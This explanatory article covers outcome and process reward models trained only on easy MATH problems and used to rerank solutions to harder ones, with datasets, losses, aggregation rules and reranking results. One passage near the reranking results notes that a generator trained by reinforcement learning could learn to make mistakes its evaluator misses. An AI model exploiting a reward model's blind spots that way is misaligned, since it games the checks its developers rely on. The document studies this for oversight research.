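# Reward and process reward models trained on easy mathematics problems

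## The problem, the data and the two kinds of reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of work, usually text from a language model. In mathematics, the work is a solution to a problem, and the score estimates whether the solution is right. Developers can use the scores to choose among many solutions that a language model writes for one problem (reranking), or to train the language model to write solutions that score higher (reinforcement learning). The model that writes the solutions is usually called the generator, and a model that scores them is called an evaluator or, in many papers, a verifier.

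Evaluators learn from labelled examples. Labels are cheap for school algebra and expensive for olympiad problems, and nobody can supply them for problems that nobody has solved. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can still get better at hard problems if people can reliably label only easy ones. They took competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, gave their models solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 only, and tested them on all five levels. The models saw at most the questions from the harder training problems.

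### Why an evaluator might carry over

The obvious approach is to train the generator itself on easy solutions, but earlier studies found that this often fails to prepare it for harder problems. It went less badly in Sun and colleagues' tests, where a generator with 7 billion parameters (a "7B" model) solved 30.0% of the test problems after training on easy solutions and 31.4% after training on all levels. Both scores are low, though, so the small gap may only mean that the generator had not learned much from the hard solutions either.

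They turned to evaluators because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, while multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them takes a few seconds. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had already given this as a reason why verifiers should help. The blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, which sets out the plans of a research team at OpenAI, estimates that the gap between what the company's hired workers could write and what they could judge corresponds to a roughly 100- to 1,000-fold difference in the computing power used to pretrain a model.

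But all of this compares checking and producing on the same task. The easy-to-hard proposal also requires an evaluator trained only on labels for easy problems to judge solutions to hard ones. The argument is that a long solution to a hard problem consists of short steps, such as expanding a bracket or substituting a value, and most of these could also appear in an easy problem. Dropping a minus sign is an error at any level of difficulty, so an evaluator that has learned to spot bad steps in easy problems might also spot them in longer solutions.

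The argument is weaker when a problem is hard because it needs a kind of step that easy problems do not contain, or when the mistake is something a step leaves out. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) gives an example. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. A generator counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour. There are ten, because after the first move Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either. The paper's reward model accepted the wrong count, even though it was trained on problems of all levels.

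A short program can compare a final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0. This final-answer reward is close to exact, but as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, it exists only for tasks that have a reference answer. A learned evaluator needs only the problem and the proposed solution, so it can score an attempt at a problem whose answer nobody knows.

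Weak-to-strong generalization, a related idea, trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, which cover the hard problems but contain mistakes. In the easy-to-hard setting, the labels are clean but cover only problems up to level 3.

Someone eventually has to trust a model on questions where no check is available, which *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls a "leap of faith on generalization". The experiments on competition mathematics avoid this leap because the hard problems have known answers, which the experimenters keep out of training and use to mark the test. Having these answers makes it possible to study generalization, but it is also the main difference between the experiment and the case that motivates it.

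### The problems: MATH, MATH500 and GSM8K

The graded problems come from MATH, a dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected from American high-school competitions and described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Each problem comes with a written solution and a final answer in a marked box, so a program can grade an attempt by comparing the boxed answers, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

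The levels from 1 to 5 follow the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. They rate difficulty for humans within each subject, from 1 for the easiest problems to 5 for the hardest, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra can be simpler than a level 3 problem in precalculus. One of the level 5 problems that Sun and colleagues discuss is to find the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that it needs 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The solution is a unit conversion and a multiplication. "Hard" is therefore a noisy label in these experiments. When Lightman and colleagues broke down their own results by difficulty, they sorted problems by how often their generator solved them instead of by these levels.

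Most later work tests on MATH500. Lightman and colleagues wanted more training problems than the original 7,500, so they moved 4,500 test problems into training and kept 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. Sun and colleagues kept the same 500 for testing, set aside another 500 for validation and trained on the rest. Their results imply that MATH500 has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, because their first baseline solved 28.2% of the easy problems (67 of 238), 12.2% of the hard ones (32 of 262) and 19.8% overall (99 of 500). A difference of one percentage point between two methods on the hard problems is therefore only two or three problems.

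GSM8K is much easier. Cobbe and colleagues paid people to write about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. GSM8K counts as easy in all the easy-to-hard experiments.

### Outcome labels and step labels

The two kinds of reward model come from two common ways of labelling a solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on every step, which records whether that step is correct. A step is usually a line of text. The next section covers how the labels turn into a training objective and how the step scores turn into a single number.

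The outcome label and the step labels for a solution can differ. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and theAI must work out how many masks he uses in two days. The generator worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and answered 12. The outcome label is positive because the answer is right, but a person labelling the steps would mark the second step wrong.

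Outcome labels cost almost nothing once the answers are known, since a program can assign them, but step labels are expensive. The largest human-made collection of the time is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress). For nearly all the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current best reward model rated highly, reasoning that a model learns more from convincing failures than from obvious ones. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer.

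The labellers could also see the correct final answer while they worked, but not a model solution. This probably made the labels better, but the answer wouldn't be available for an unsolved problem. It is also a reason to think that the labels on level 1 to 3 problems, the only ones Sun and colleagues use, are closer to what people could supply without that help.

Their second source of data involves no human labellers. *MetaMath* (2023) expands the set of problems in GSM8K and MATH by having a language model reword the questions and turn some of them round so that the solver has to reason backwards. This provides questions and written solutions. For labels on the steps, Sun and colleagues pair it with the dataset from *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which showed how to produce such labels automatically. As *MM-PRM* (2025) summarises, the method cuts a solution off after some step, has a language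 model finish it many times, and counts how many of the continuations reach the correct answer. The step is probably sound if nine out of ten do, while if none do, the solution probably contains a mistake by that point.

Unlike human labels, these labels estimate whether the model completing a solution can still reach the correct answer from a given step. A sound but difficult step may get a low estimate because the model cannot complete the solution from there, and a mistaken step may get a high one because the model corrects the mistake later. The method also needs the correct final answer, so it reduces the need for human labellers but doesn't work on problems whose answers are unknown. In October 2026, *LeanPRM* (2026) still named human annotators and sampled continuations as the main sources of step labels.

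### Verifiers before 2024

Cobbe and colleagues established the basic recipe in 2021. They trained a generator briefly on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier on the labelled solutions. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. With too few training problems the verifier didn't help, apparently because it memorised answers before it learned anything general about reasoning. Sampling more than about 400 solutions per problem at test time made results worse, because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. Later experiments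 tested whether such cues, learned from easy problems, still work on hard ones.

A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K. With 96 samples per problem, majority voting (taking the most common final answer) left 22.3% of the answers wrong. Reranking with an ORM reduced this to 14.8%, and with a PRM to 14.1%, so the step labels made little difference to final accuracy. The share of right answers that rested on a faulty step also fell, from 11.4% to 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. The comparison is not clean, because the PRM was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions and started as a copy of the ORM. Oddly, the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). It seems that recognising a good step was easier to learn than working out the answer, which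 is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use an evaluator on harder problems than it was trained on.

Lightman and colleagues then repeated the comparison on MATH with a stronger model and far more step labels, and the PRM did clearly better. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of MATH500, while the ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment, since most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, and a label showing where an attempt failed is much more informative than one showing only that it failed. On 234 questions from recent exams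 in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

In all of this work, the evaluators were tested on problems about as difficult as their training problems. The fresh exams changed the source and subject of the problems more than they deliberately raised the difficulty. The one partial exception is a side test in which Uesato and colleagues applied their GSM8K models to 633 prealgebra problems from MATH. The error rate was 67.6% with voting, 65.4% with ORM reranking and 67.7% with PRM reranking, so the large gain from reranking on GSM8K had nearly vanished. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the problems also looked different and the generator failed on two thirds of them, but it does show that transfer to harder problems could not be assumed.

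The 2024 scores are mainly useful for comparing training methods on the same generator, because level 5 problems that were hard for Llemma, the open mathematics model used then, are no longer as hard for much smaller models. The best 7B model that Sun and colleagues trained from Llemma scored 34.0% on MATH500 with one solution per problem, a point above the previous best from reinforcement learning, in *Math-Shepherd*. A 34B model, also trained from Llemma, reached 52.5% with 1,024 solutions per problem to choose from. The 1.7B model that Agnihotri and Kapoor started from in November 2026 scored 72.2% before they trained it.

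## How a reward model is trained on easy problems and applied to hard ones

Sun and colleagues train separate copies of Llemma, at both 7B and 34B, as a generator that writes solutions and an evaluator that scores them. After training on the easy problems, neither model gets further training before it is applied to the hard ones. The two models can differ in size, so a 34B evaluator can score solutions from a 7B generator, or vice versa.

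### Fine-tuning the generator

The generator is trained first because the ORM learns from solutions that the generator writes. Llemma continues whatever text it receives, so it needs some fine-tuning before it reliably writes solutions in a fixed format. This fine-tuning uses easy problems, each followed by a worked solution. It raises the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the solution, given the text before it.

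The written solutions in MATH skip many steps, which makes them hard for a language model to imitate. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they wrote out a solution in that style before answering. Sun and colleagues therefore use solutions written by other language models. One set of experiments uses solutions from PRM800K, and the generator trains on the steps that the labellers marked as correct. The other uses solutions from MetaMath, which has ten or more for some questions. The generator trains on at most three solutions per question in each pass through the data, so that it doesn't memorise these questions.

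The solutions put each step on its own line. The generator learns this format, so a program can split its output into steps at the line breaks.

Too much fine-tuning can make a generator less useful for reranking. Cobbe and colleagues stopped after two passes through their data because the sampled solutions began to grow too similar after that. More training still improved the model's single best attempt but made a set of 100 attempts less likely to include a correct one. Sun and colleagues make three passes.

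### Training the evaluator on easy labels

A language model normally outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, indicating how likely that token is to come next. The evaluator has an extra output, called a scalar head, that gives a single number. This number is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and used as the probability that the solution or step is correct. The head can be very small. Cobbe and colleagues used two parameters, which shift and scale the model's existing output for one reserved token.

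Some later evaluators have no extra head. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) asks the model whether the steps so far are correct and compares its outputs for the tokens "+" and "−". The models in *ScalePRM* (2025) write their verdicts in words, and one version writes out its reasons first, which makes it a generative verifier. The labels and how the scores are used stay much the same.

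Training compares each prediction with its label. For a predicted probability p and a label y, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy:

ℓ(p, y) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

If a step is correct, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Sun and colleagues describe what their models predict without writing out a loss, but Lightman and colleagues train their PRM with this one. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made almost no difference.

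**The outcome reward model.** An ORM makes a prediction after every token of the solution, and all of these predictions have the same target. For a solution with T tokens and outcome label y, the loss is

ORM loss = (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(pₜ, y), with t running from 1 to T.

The ORM scores a new solution using only its last prediction. Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier trained to predict at every token with one trained to predict only at the end. The second learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, and the first overtook it. They suspect that the extra predictions lead the model to evaluate the reasoning throughout the solution instead of memorising final answers. If so, these predictions should matter even more in the easy-to-hard setting, since memorised answers to easy problems are no use on hard ones.

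The early predictions are forecasts of whether the solution will reach the right answer. Halfway through a solution, expected loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of solutions with the same beginning that reach the right answer.

To get training data, Sun and colleagues sample 32 solutions to every question. The generator picks each token from the 20 most probable candidates at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the likelier ones. A program labels each solution right or wrong by its final answer. The researchers then keep the ratio of right to wrong solutions for each question between 1:3 and 3:1. For example, if a question has 2 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, at most 6 of the wrong ones can stay. A question that the generator always gets right or always gets wrong can't meet this condition and presumably drops out.

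Without this balancing, an ORM could lower its training loss just by learning which questions the generator usually solves, which wouldn't help it choose between two solutions to the same question. But the balancing creates a mismatch between training and testing. In training, at least a quarter of the solutions to each question are right, while the 7B generator trained on PRM800K solved only 12.2% of the hard test problems with one attempt each. The ORM may therefore score solutions to hard problems too highly. This matters less for reranking, which only compares solutions to the same problem, because a bias that raises all of their scores in proportion doesn't change which one is chosen.

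**The process reward model.** A PRM makes one prediction per step, after the step's last token. If a solution has K labelled steps with labels z₁ to z_K, and the model predicts qₖ for step k, the loss is

PRM loss = (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(qₖ, zₖ), with k running from 1 to K.

Each qₖ depends only on the problem and the steps up to and including step k. Sun and colleagues count neutral steps as correct. The PRM800K labellers nearly always stopped at the first wrong step, so a typical faulty solution contributes a few steps labelled 1 followed by one labelled 0. About 73% of the labelled steps in the whole dataset are correct.

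The PRM and the ORM also learn from different solutions. The PRM trains on the released datasets, so with PRM800K it learns from GPT-4's mistakes. The ORM trains on solutions sampled from the model it will later judge. This gives the PRM more informative labels and the ORM more relevant text, so Sun and colleagues measure both differences at once when they compare the two.

Sun and colleagues introduced the outcome and process reward model (OPRM), which trains on the data for both of the other models. It learns to judge each step and, at the final answer, the solution as a whole. In effect, its loss is the sum of the two losses above, with each solution contributing the term that fits its labels.

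A PRM trained on PRM800K rarely gets a label for the end of a wrong solution, because the labelling usually stops earlier. The outcome data give the OPRM many such labels. But step and outcome labels can disagree. Suppose a solution has three correct steps followed by an error. The step labels for the first three are 1, while the outcome label is 0. If the outcome label applies at every token, as it does in the ORM, it lowers the scores of those three steps. The OPRM's score for an early step then combines whether the step is right with how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer.

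*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) later combined the same two kinds of information in each label. Its method completes the solution from a given step and checks the final answer. If the answer is correct, it adds a discounted reward to the step's own label.

### Turning step scores into one score

The evaluator scores a new solution by processing it once from beginning to end. An ORM gives one number, while a PRM or an OPRM gives a number at the end of each line and another at the final token. These numbers must be reduced to a single score before the solution can be ranked against others. The table shows four ways of doing this for two invented four-step solutions.

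| Rule | Solution A: 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.97 | Solution B: 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (the lowest step score) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Product (all step scores multiplied) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Mean (the average step score) | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| Last step (the final score only) | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Solution A has three steps that look sound and one that is probably wrong. It ranks below B by the minimum and the product, but above B by the mean and the last-step score. One wrong step is usually enough to spoil a solution, so the minimum and the product are better suited to scoring solutions. The mean also becomes less sensitive to a single wrong step as solutions get longer. With one step at 0.40 and nineteen at 0.97, the mean is still 0.94.

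If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues define their solution score this way, and so does *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025).

But the product of the step scores shrinks as solutions get longer. If every step scores 0.97, the product is 0.86 for a 5-step solution and about 0.54 for a 20-step solution, although the minimum is 0.97 for both. A 5-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.65 and the rest at 0.97 has a product of 0.58, so it would rank above the 20-step solution.

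This penalty is sometimes justified. If a generator makes a mistake in 3% of its steps, a 20-step solution has only a 54% chance of containing none. But an evaluator may also give correct steps 0.97 only because they differ from its training data, and the product then repeats that small reduction twenty times. This is more likely to affect an evaluator trained on easy problems than one trained on all levels, because hard problems tend to need longer solutions and their steps are less like those in the easy training data. The harm is limited because the solutions being compared all answer the same problem. It is greatest when the correct solutions to a problem are long and the wrong ones take a shortcut.

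Lightman and colleagues also noticed a slight bias against longer solutions, but the choice of rule hardly affected their results. Their PRM reached 78.2% on MATH500 with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Sun and colleagues compared seven rules, including the maximum and two averages based on odds. The product worked well for weighted voting and the minimum for best-of-n, so they used those in their main experiments. A likely reason is that best-of-n depends on the single highest score, and the product can easily give that score to an unusually short solution, whereas a vote averages over many solutions of different lengths.

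The last-step score did poorly with the PRMs trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better with the OPRMs and the PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. This fits the way the labels work. The PRM800K models were trained on few steps that come after a mistake, so they may score a last step highly if it follows correctly from an earlier wrong result. For the OPRMs and the Math-Shepherd PRMs, the label on the last step indicates whether the final answer is right.

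### Choosing an answer from many solutions

Suppose the generator writes n solutions to a problem. Solution i ends in the answer aᵢ and the evaluator gives it the score rᵢ. Best-of-n returns the answer of the solution with the highest score:

best-of-n answer = aⱼ, where j is the solution with the largest rⱼ.

Weighted voting first groups the solutions by their final answer. It adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total:

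S(a) = Σ rᵢ over all solutions i with aᵢ = a

weighted-voting answer = the a with the largest S(a).

Majority voting is the special case in which every score is 1. Cobbe and colleagues tried another way to combine voting with verifier scores, giving one vote to each of the highest-scoring solutions and none to the rest. Letting the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 solutions, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. Best-of-n also works for proofs and computer programs because, unlike the voting methods, it doesn't need answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or expressions.

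Sun and colleagues illustrate weighted voting with the level 5 problem about the robot in the hallway. The robot travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours, or 400 metres an hour, so it travels 10 metres in 90 seconds, which is a fortieth of an hour. The most common answer was 36, which results from dividing 90 by 2.5 without converting the units.

| Answer | Votes | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
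| 36 (wrong) | 139 | 11.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 (right) | 99 | 23.7 | 0.24 |

Majority voting returns 36 and weighted voting returns 10. An answer's total score is its number of votes v times its average score m, so the right answer beats a wrong one when

v(right) × m(right) > v(wrong) × m(wrong),

or, after dividing both sides by v(right) × m(wrong),

m(right) / m(wrong) > v(wrong) / v(right).

The right answer wins when its advantage in average score is larger than the wrong answer's advantage in votes. In the hallway problem, the wrong answer, 36, has 1.40 times as many votes as the right answer, 10, but the solutions ending in 10 have an average score 2.9 times as high. This works even when the scores are low. On average, the evaluator gives the right solutions only a 24% chance of being right, but it gives the wrong ones a much lower chance.

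Their other example is a level 4 problem that asks for the number of sides of a regular polygon whose interior angles are 6.5 times its exterior angles. The right answer is 15. The most common answer was 0, from solutions that misused the formula for the sum of the angles, arrived at the equation 6.5 = 180 and concluded that no such polygon exists. This answer had 132 votes against 94 for the right one, again a ratio of 1.40. But its total score was 0.03 against 17.3, so the right solutions had an average score about 800 times as high. In the hallway problem, the faulty solutions leave out a unit conversion but do the remaining arithmetic correctly, which may be why the evaluator marked them down less. Sun and colleagues chose both examples to show the method succeeding, so the examples can't be used to judge how often it succeeds.

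Weighted voting and best-of-n behave very differently when the evaluator is unreliable, as it may well be on problems harder than the ones it trained on. If its scores for hard problems were unrelated to correctness, then with enough solutions every answer would have about the same average score. Weighted voting would then give the same result as majority voting, while best-of-n would give the answer of a solution picked at random. Best-of-n can also fail because of a single overrated solution. Sun and colleagues print one solution for each answer to the hallway problem. The right one scores 0.74 and the wrong one 0.000067, but the scores for the wrong answer total 11.3, so as many as 15 wrong solutions could have scored above 0.74. If one of those scored higher than every right solution, best-of-n would return the wrong answer, 36, even though weighted voting returns the right answer from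 the same scores.

Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting did better than best-of-n, whereas Lightman and colleagues had found no noticeable benefit from it. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weaker base model and harder problems made their reward models less reliable, so the highest-scoring solution was more often one that the reward model had overrated. *VeriGate* (2026) also describes process reward models as vulnerable to bias and to differences between their training data and the data they judge.

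Weighted voting can also fail on hard problems, where the right answer may be rare. If 10 solutions reach the right answer and 200 reach the same wrong one, the right solutions need an average score more than 20 times as high to win. If no solution reaches the right answer, neither method can select it. The accuracy of any reranking method is therefore limited to pass@n, the share of problems with at least one right solution among the n samples.

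### What "no supervision on hard problems" leaves out

Even without labels for hard problems, knowledge about hard mathematics can reach the generator and the evaluator in several ways.

The most important factor is pretraining. Llemma is Code Llama, a programming model, trained further on a large collection of mathematical text, which is bound to include material harder than level 3. If a hard problem needs a kind of step that easy problems don't contain, an evaluator made from Llemma may still recognise it from pretraining. In that case the easy labels mainly teach the model to report judgements it could already make, and successful transfer depends on how much hard mathematics the base model has learned.

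The test problems may also be in the pretraining data. Lightman and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4's data contained some MATH problems, since people discuss them on several websites. They searched for MATH problems in the 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text that they used for extra training, but they searched for matching strings, which misses reworded problems. They saw no clear signs of memorisation. They also noted that their reward model often picked out correct solutions to problems that the generator almost never solved. The generator solved one of these problems, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, in about one attempt in a thousand, and a model that had memorised the answer would presumably do better. This is some reassurance about GPT-4, but Llemma had different training data.

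Sun and colleagues call the example solutions "simulated human demonstrations", but GPT-4 wrote the ones in PRM800K and ChatGPT wrote the ones in MetaMath. Although the example problems are easy, both models are much stronger than Llemma and can solve many of the hard problems too. A generator that imitates their solutions may pick up habits that also help on hard problems, such as writing out every step or defining the variables first. People could also write such solutions to easy problems, so using models is more a shortcut than a flaw, but the experiment doesn't show that solutions written by people would work equally well.

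PRM800K also depends on hard problems in two other ways. Before GPT-4 wrote the solutions, Lightman and colleagues taught it the format by fine-tuning it on its own solutions to MATH training problems, not just easy ones, selecting correct solutions using the known answers. They also kept retraining the reward model that picked solutions for the labellers, using all the newest labels, whatever the level of the problem. Labels for hard problems therefore influenced which solutions to easy problems are in PRM800K. The effect is probably small, since it changes the choice of examples and not their labels.

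Sun and colleagues also use answers to hard problems in reinforcement learning, because they choose which version of a model to keep by its accuracy on validation problems from all difficulty levels.

These sources matter less when comparing two methods that start from the same Llemma model and the same example solutions. Both methods benefit from them, so a difference between the methods is still informative. Lightman and colleagues make the same argument about test problems in the pretraining data. The results are harder to extend to the problems that motivate the research. An evaluator for an unsolved problem would still have been trained on the standard techniques. But if the solution needs a new idea, the evaluator would have to judge something that appeared nowhere in its training data, and level 5 competition problems don't test this.

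## Reranking experiments on MATH and on programming problems

The simplest way to use an evaluator is to leave the generator unchanged and have the evaluator choose among its solutions. Sun and colleagues had their generators write up to 1,024 solutions to every problem in MATH500, then applied majority voting, weighted voting and best-of-n to the same solutions, so any difference in accuracy must come from how each method chooses. Majority voting is the natural baseline because it ignores the evaluator's scores.

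### Generators without an evaluator

The table shows how well the generators do on their own after training on either easy solutions only or solutions from all levels. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it gives one solution per problem. The other columns use majority voting over 256 sampled solutions.

| Generator and training data | Greedy, easy only (%) | Greedy, all levels (%) | Voting, easy only (%) | Voting, all levels (%) |
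|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 19.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| 34B, PRM800K | 24.8 | 25.6 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| 7B, MetaMath | 30.0 | 31.4 | 42.4 | 41.6 |
| 34B, MetaMath | 32.2 | 35.4 | 43.4 | 45.6 |

Training a generator without the hard PRM800K solutions lowers its accuracy by at most 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Without the hard MetaMath solutions, the 34B model loses 3.2 points under greedy decoding, while the 7B model scores slightly higher without them when voting is used. Sun and colleagues suspect that models mostly learn a format from the PRM800K solutions, which they consider lower in quality, but also learn how to solve problems from the MetaMath solutions. If so, leaving out the hard PRM800K solutions would make little difference to a generator.

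The 7B generators trained only on hard solutions scored 18.4% with PRM800K and 30.4% with MetaMath under greedy decoding, so the difficulty of the training problems makes little difference to the overall score. Fine-tuning matters much more. With only four easy PRM800K examples in its prompt, the 7B base model scored 24.4% when voting over 256 samples, compared with 36.0% after fine-tuning on easy solutions.

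Some studies of generalization report how much of the gap between limited and full supervision a method closes. Sun and colleagues did not use this measure because their easy-trained models sometimes beat the fully supervised ones. For most of the generators in the table, there is almost no gap.

### What the evaluator adds

The best overall result is 52.5%, from a 34B generator and a 34B OPRM using weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem. Both models learned only from easy PRM800K data. Greedy decoding with the same generator gives 24.8%, but most of the difference comes from sampling and voting, because majority voting over the same 1,024 solutions reaches about 46.5%. The evaluator adds about 6 points, or 30 problems.

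The values in the next table are for the 34B generator with the 34B OPRM. They are approximate because Sun and colleagues published most of their reranking results as curves.

| Solutions per problem | Majority voting (%) | Weighted voting (%) | Best-of-n (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.8 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| 16 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| 64 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 45.3 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 51.0 | 46.3 |
| 1,024 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 46.3 |

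Weighted voting with 64 solutions does better than majority voting with 1,024, so the evaluator can replace a 16-fold increase in sampling. This also holds for the 7B pair, where weighted voting reaches about 37.9% with 64 solutions, compared with about 37.1% for majority voting with 1,024.

Weighted voting's advantage over majority voting shrinks from 5 points with 4 solutions to under 3 with 16, then grows again. With only a few solutions, the votes are often tied and the scores break the tie. Majority voting then narrows the gap, but it stops improving at around 256 solutions, because an answer that leads by then will usually still lead after 1,024. Weighted voting keeps improving, probably because many solutions score close to zero, as in the polygon example, so only a few decide the vote and the totals need more solutions to stabilize.

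These results are good evidence that the easy-trained scores contain information about correctness that the vote counts don't. Accuracy also improved on the hard problems, which make up just over half of MATH500. But the generator wrote these solutions without any feedback from the evaluator. In reinforcement learning, it would get that feedback and could learn to make the kinds of mistakes the evaluator misses. The hallway problem also showed that an evaluator can rank solutions well even when its absolute scores are poor, and those scores need to be accurate when someone is deciding whether to trust a single solution to a new problem.

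Sun and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do, because weighted voting's advantage over majority voting is larger on the harder problems. But this comparison measures only the benefit of adding an evaluator. Measuring how much an evaluator loses by training only on easy problems would require reranking the same pool with a second evaluator trained on all levels, and every evaluator in the reranking curves was trained on easy problems. The generators in the table above lost little from the same restriction.

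### Outcome labels, step labels and both together

The next table compares the three kinds of evaluator under weighted voting with 1,024 solutions per problem. The values again come from curves and are approximate.

| Generator, evaluator and data | Majority voting (%) | ORM (%) | PRM (%) | OPRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 7B, PRM800K | 37.1 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 42.7 |
| 34B, 34B, PRM800K | 46.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 52.5 |
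| 34B, 7B, PRM800K | 46.5 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| 7B, 7B, MetaMath and Math-Shepherd | 42.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.9 |

On PRM800K, the ORM and the PRM do about equally well. By contrast, Lightman and colleagues, who had a stronger base model and step labels from every level, found that their PRM was well ahead of their ORM on the same 500 problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that an ORM in practice also learns to judge the steps, since its predictions agree with a PRM's more often than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The transfer also doesn't depend on human step labels, since an ORM trained only on the final answers to easy problems adds around 3 points.

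The OPRM is clearly ahead on PRM800K, by about 2 points in the 7B pair and more than 2.5 in the 34B pair, or roughly a dozen problems in each. It leads in all three rows, but they share the same 500 test problems, so they are not independent confirmations.

Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to step and outcome labels capturing different aspects of a solution. The outcome data cover the ends of wrong solutions, which the PRM800K step labels mostly miss. The outcome data also add solutions from the generator whose work the evaluator will later judge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new labels from that of the new solutions.

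With Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, the OPRM's advantage over the PRM shrinks to less than a point, which Sun and colleagues don't consider a significant improvement. They think this is because the step labels already come from final answers, so an additional outcome label mostly repeats the same information. They take the result as a sign that human and automatic step labels still differ substantially.

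Evaluators also had less room to improve results in the MetaMath experiment. Even the OPRM is less than 2 points above majority voting, and on the hard problems alone it is no better. With a single attempt, the MetaMath generator is much stronger than the PRM800K one, at 30.0% against 19.8%, but after weighted voting the two 7B systems are only about a point apart. The gain of 5 or 6 points on PRM800K is therefore partly due to its generator, whose most common answer was often wrong when the pool contained a better one. Other generators would not necessarily gain as much.

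### Voting against picking one solution, and the size of the evaluator

Weighted voting beats best-of-n by a wide margin in most of these experiments. The approximate results below are for the PRM800K OPRMs with 1,024 solutions per problem.

| Generator | Evaluator | Majority voting (%) | Weighted voting (%) | Best-of-n (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 37.1 | 42.7 | 36.7 |
| 7B | 34B | 37.1 | 46.3 | 44.3 |
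| 34B | 7B | 46.5 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| 34B | 34B | 46.5 | 52.5 | 46.3 |

When the generator and evaluator are the same size, best-of-n with a large pool is no more accurate than majority voting, which doesn't use the evaluator. It is less accurate than majority voting when a 7B OPRM scores a 34B generator's solutions. With the weaker evaluators, best-of-n accuracy falls as the pool grows. When the 7B ORM is used to choose among the 34B generator's solutions, accuracy peaks at about 38.4% with 64 solutions and falls to about 37.3% with 1,024, because the larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the ORM overrates. Cobbe and colleagues found the same decline on GSM8K with an evaluator trained on problems as difficult as the test problems, so it can occur without training on easy problems.

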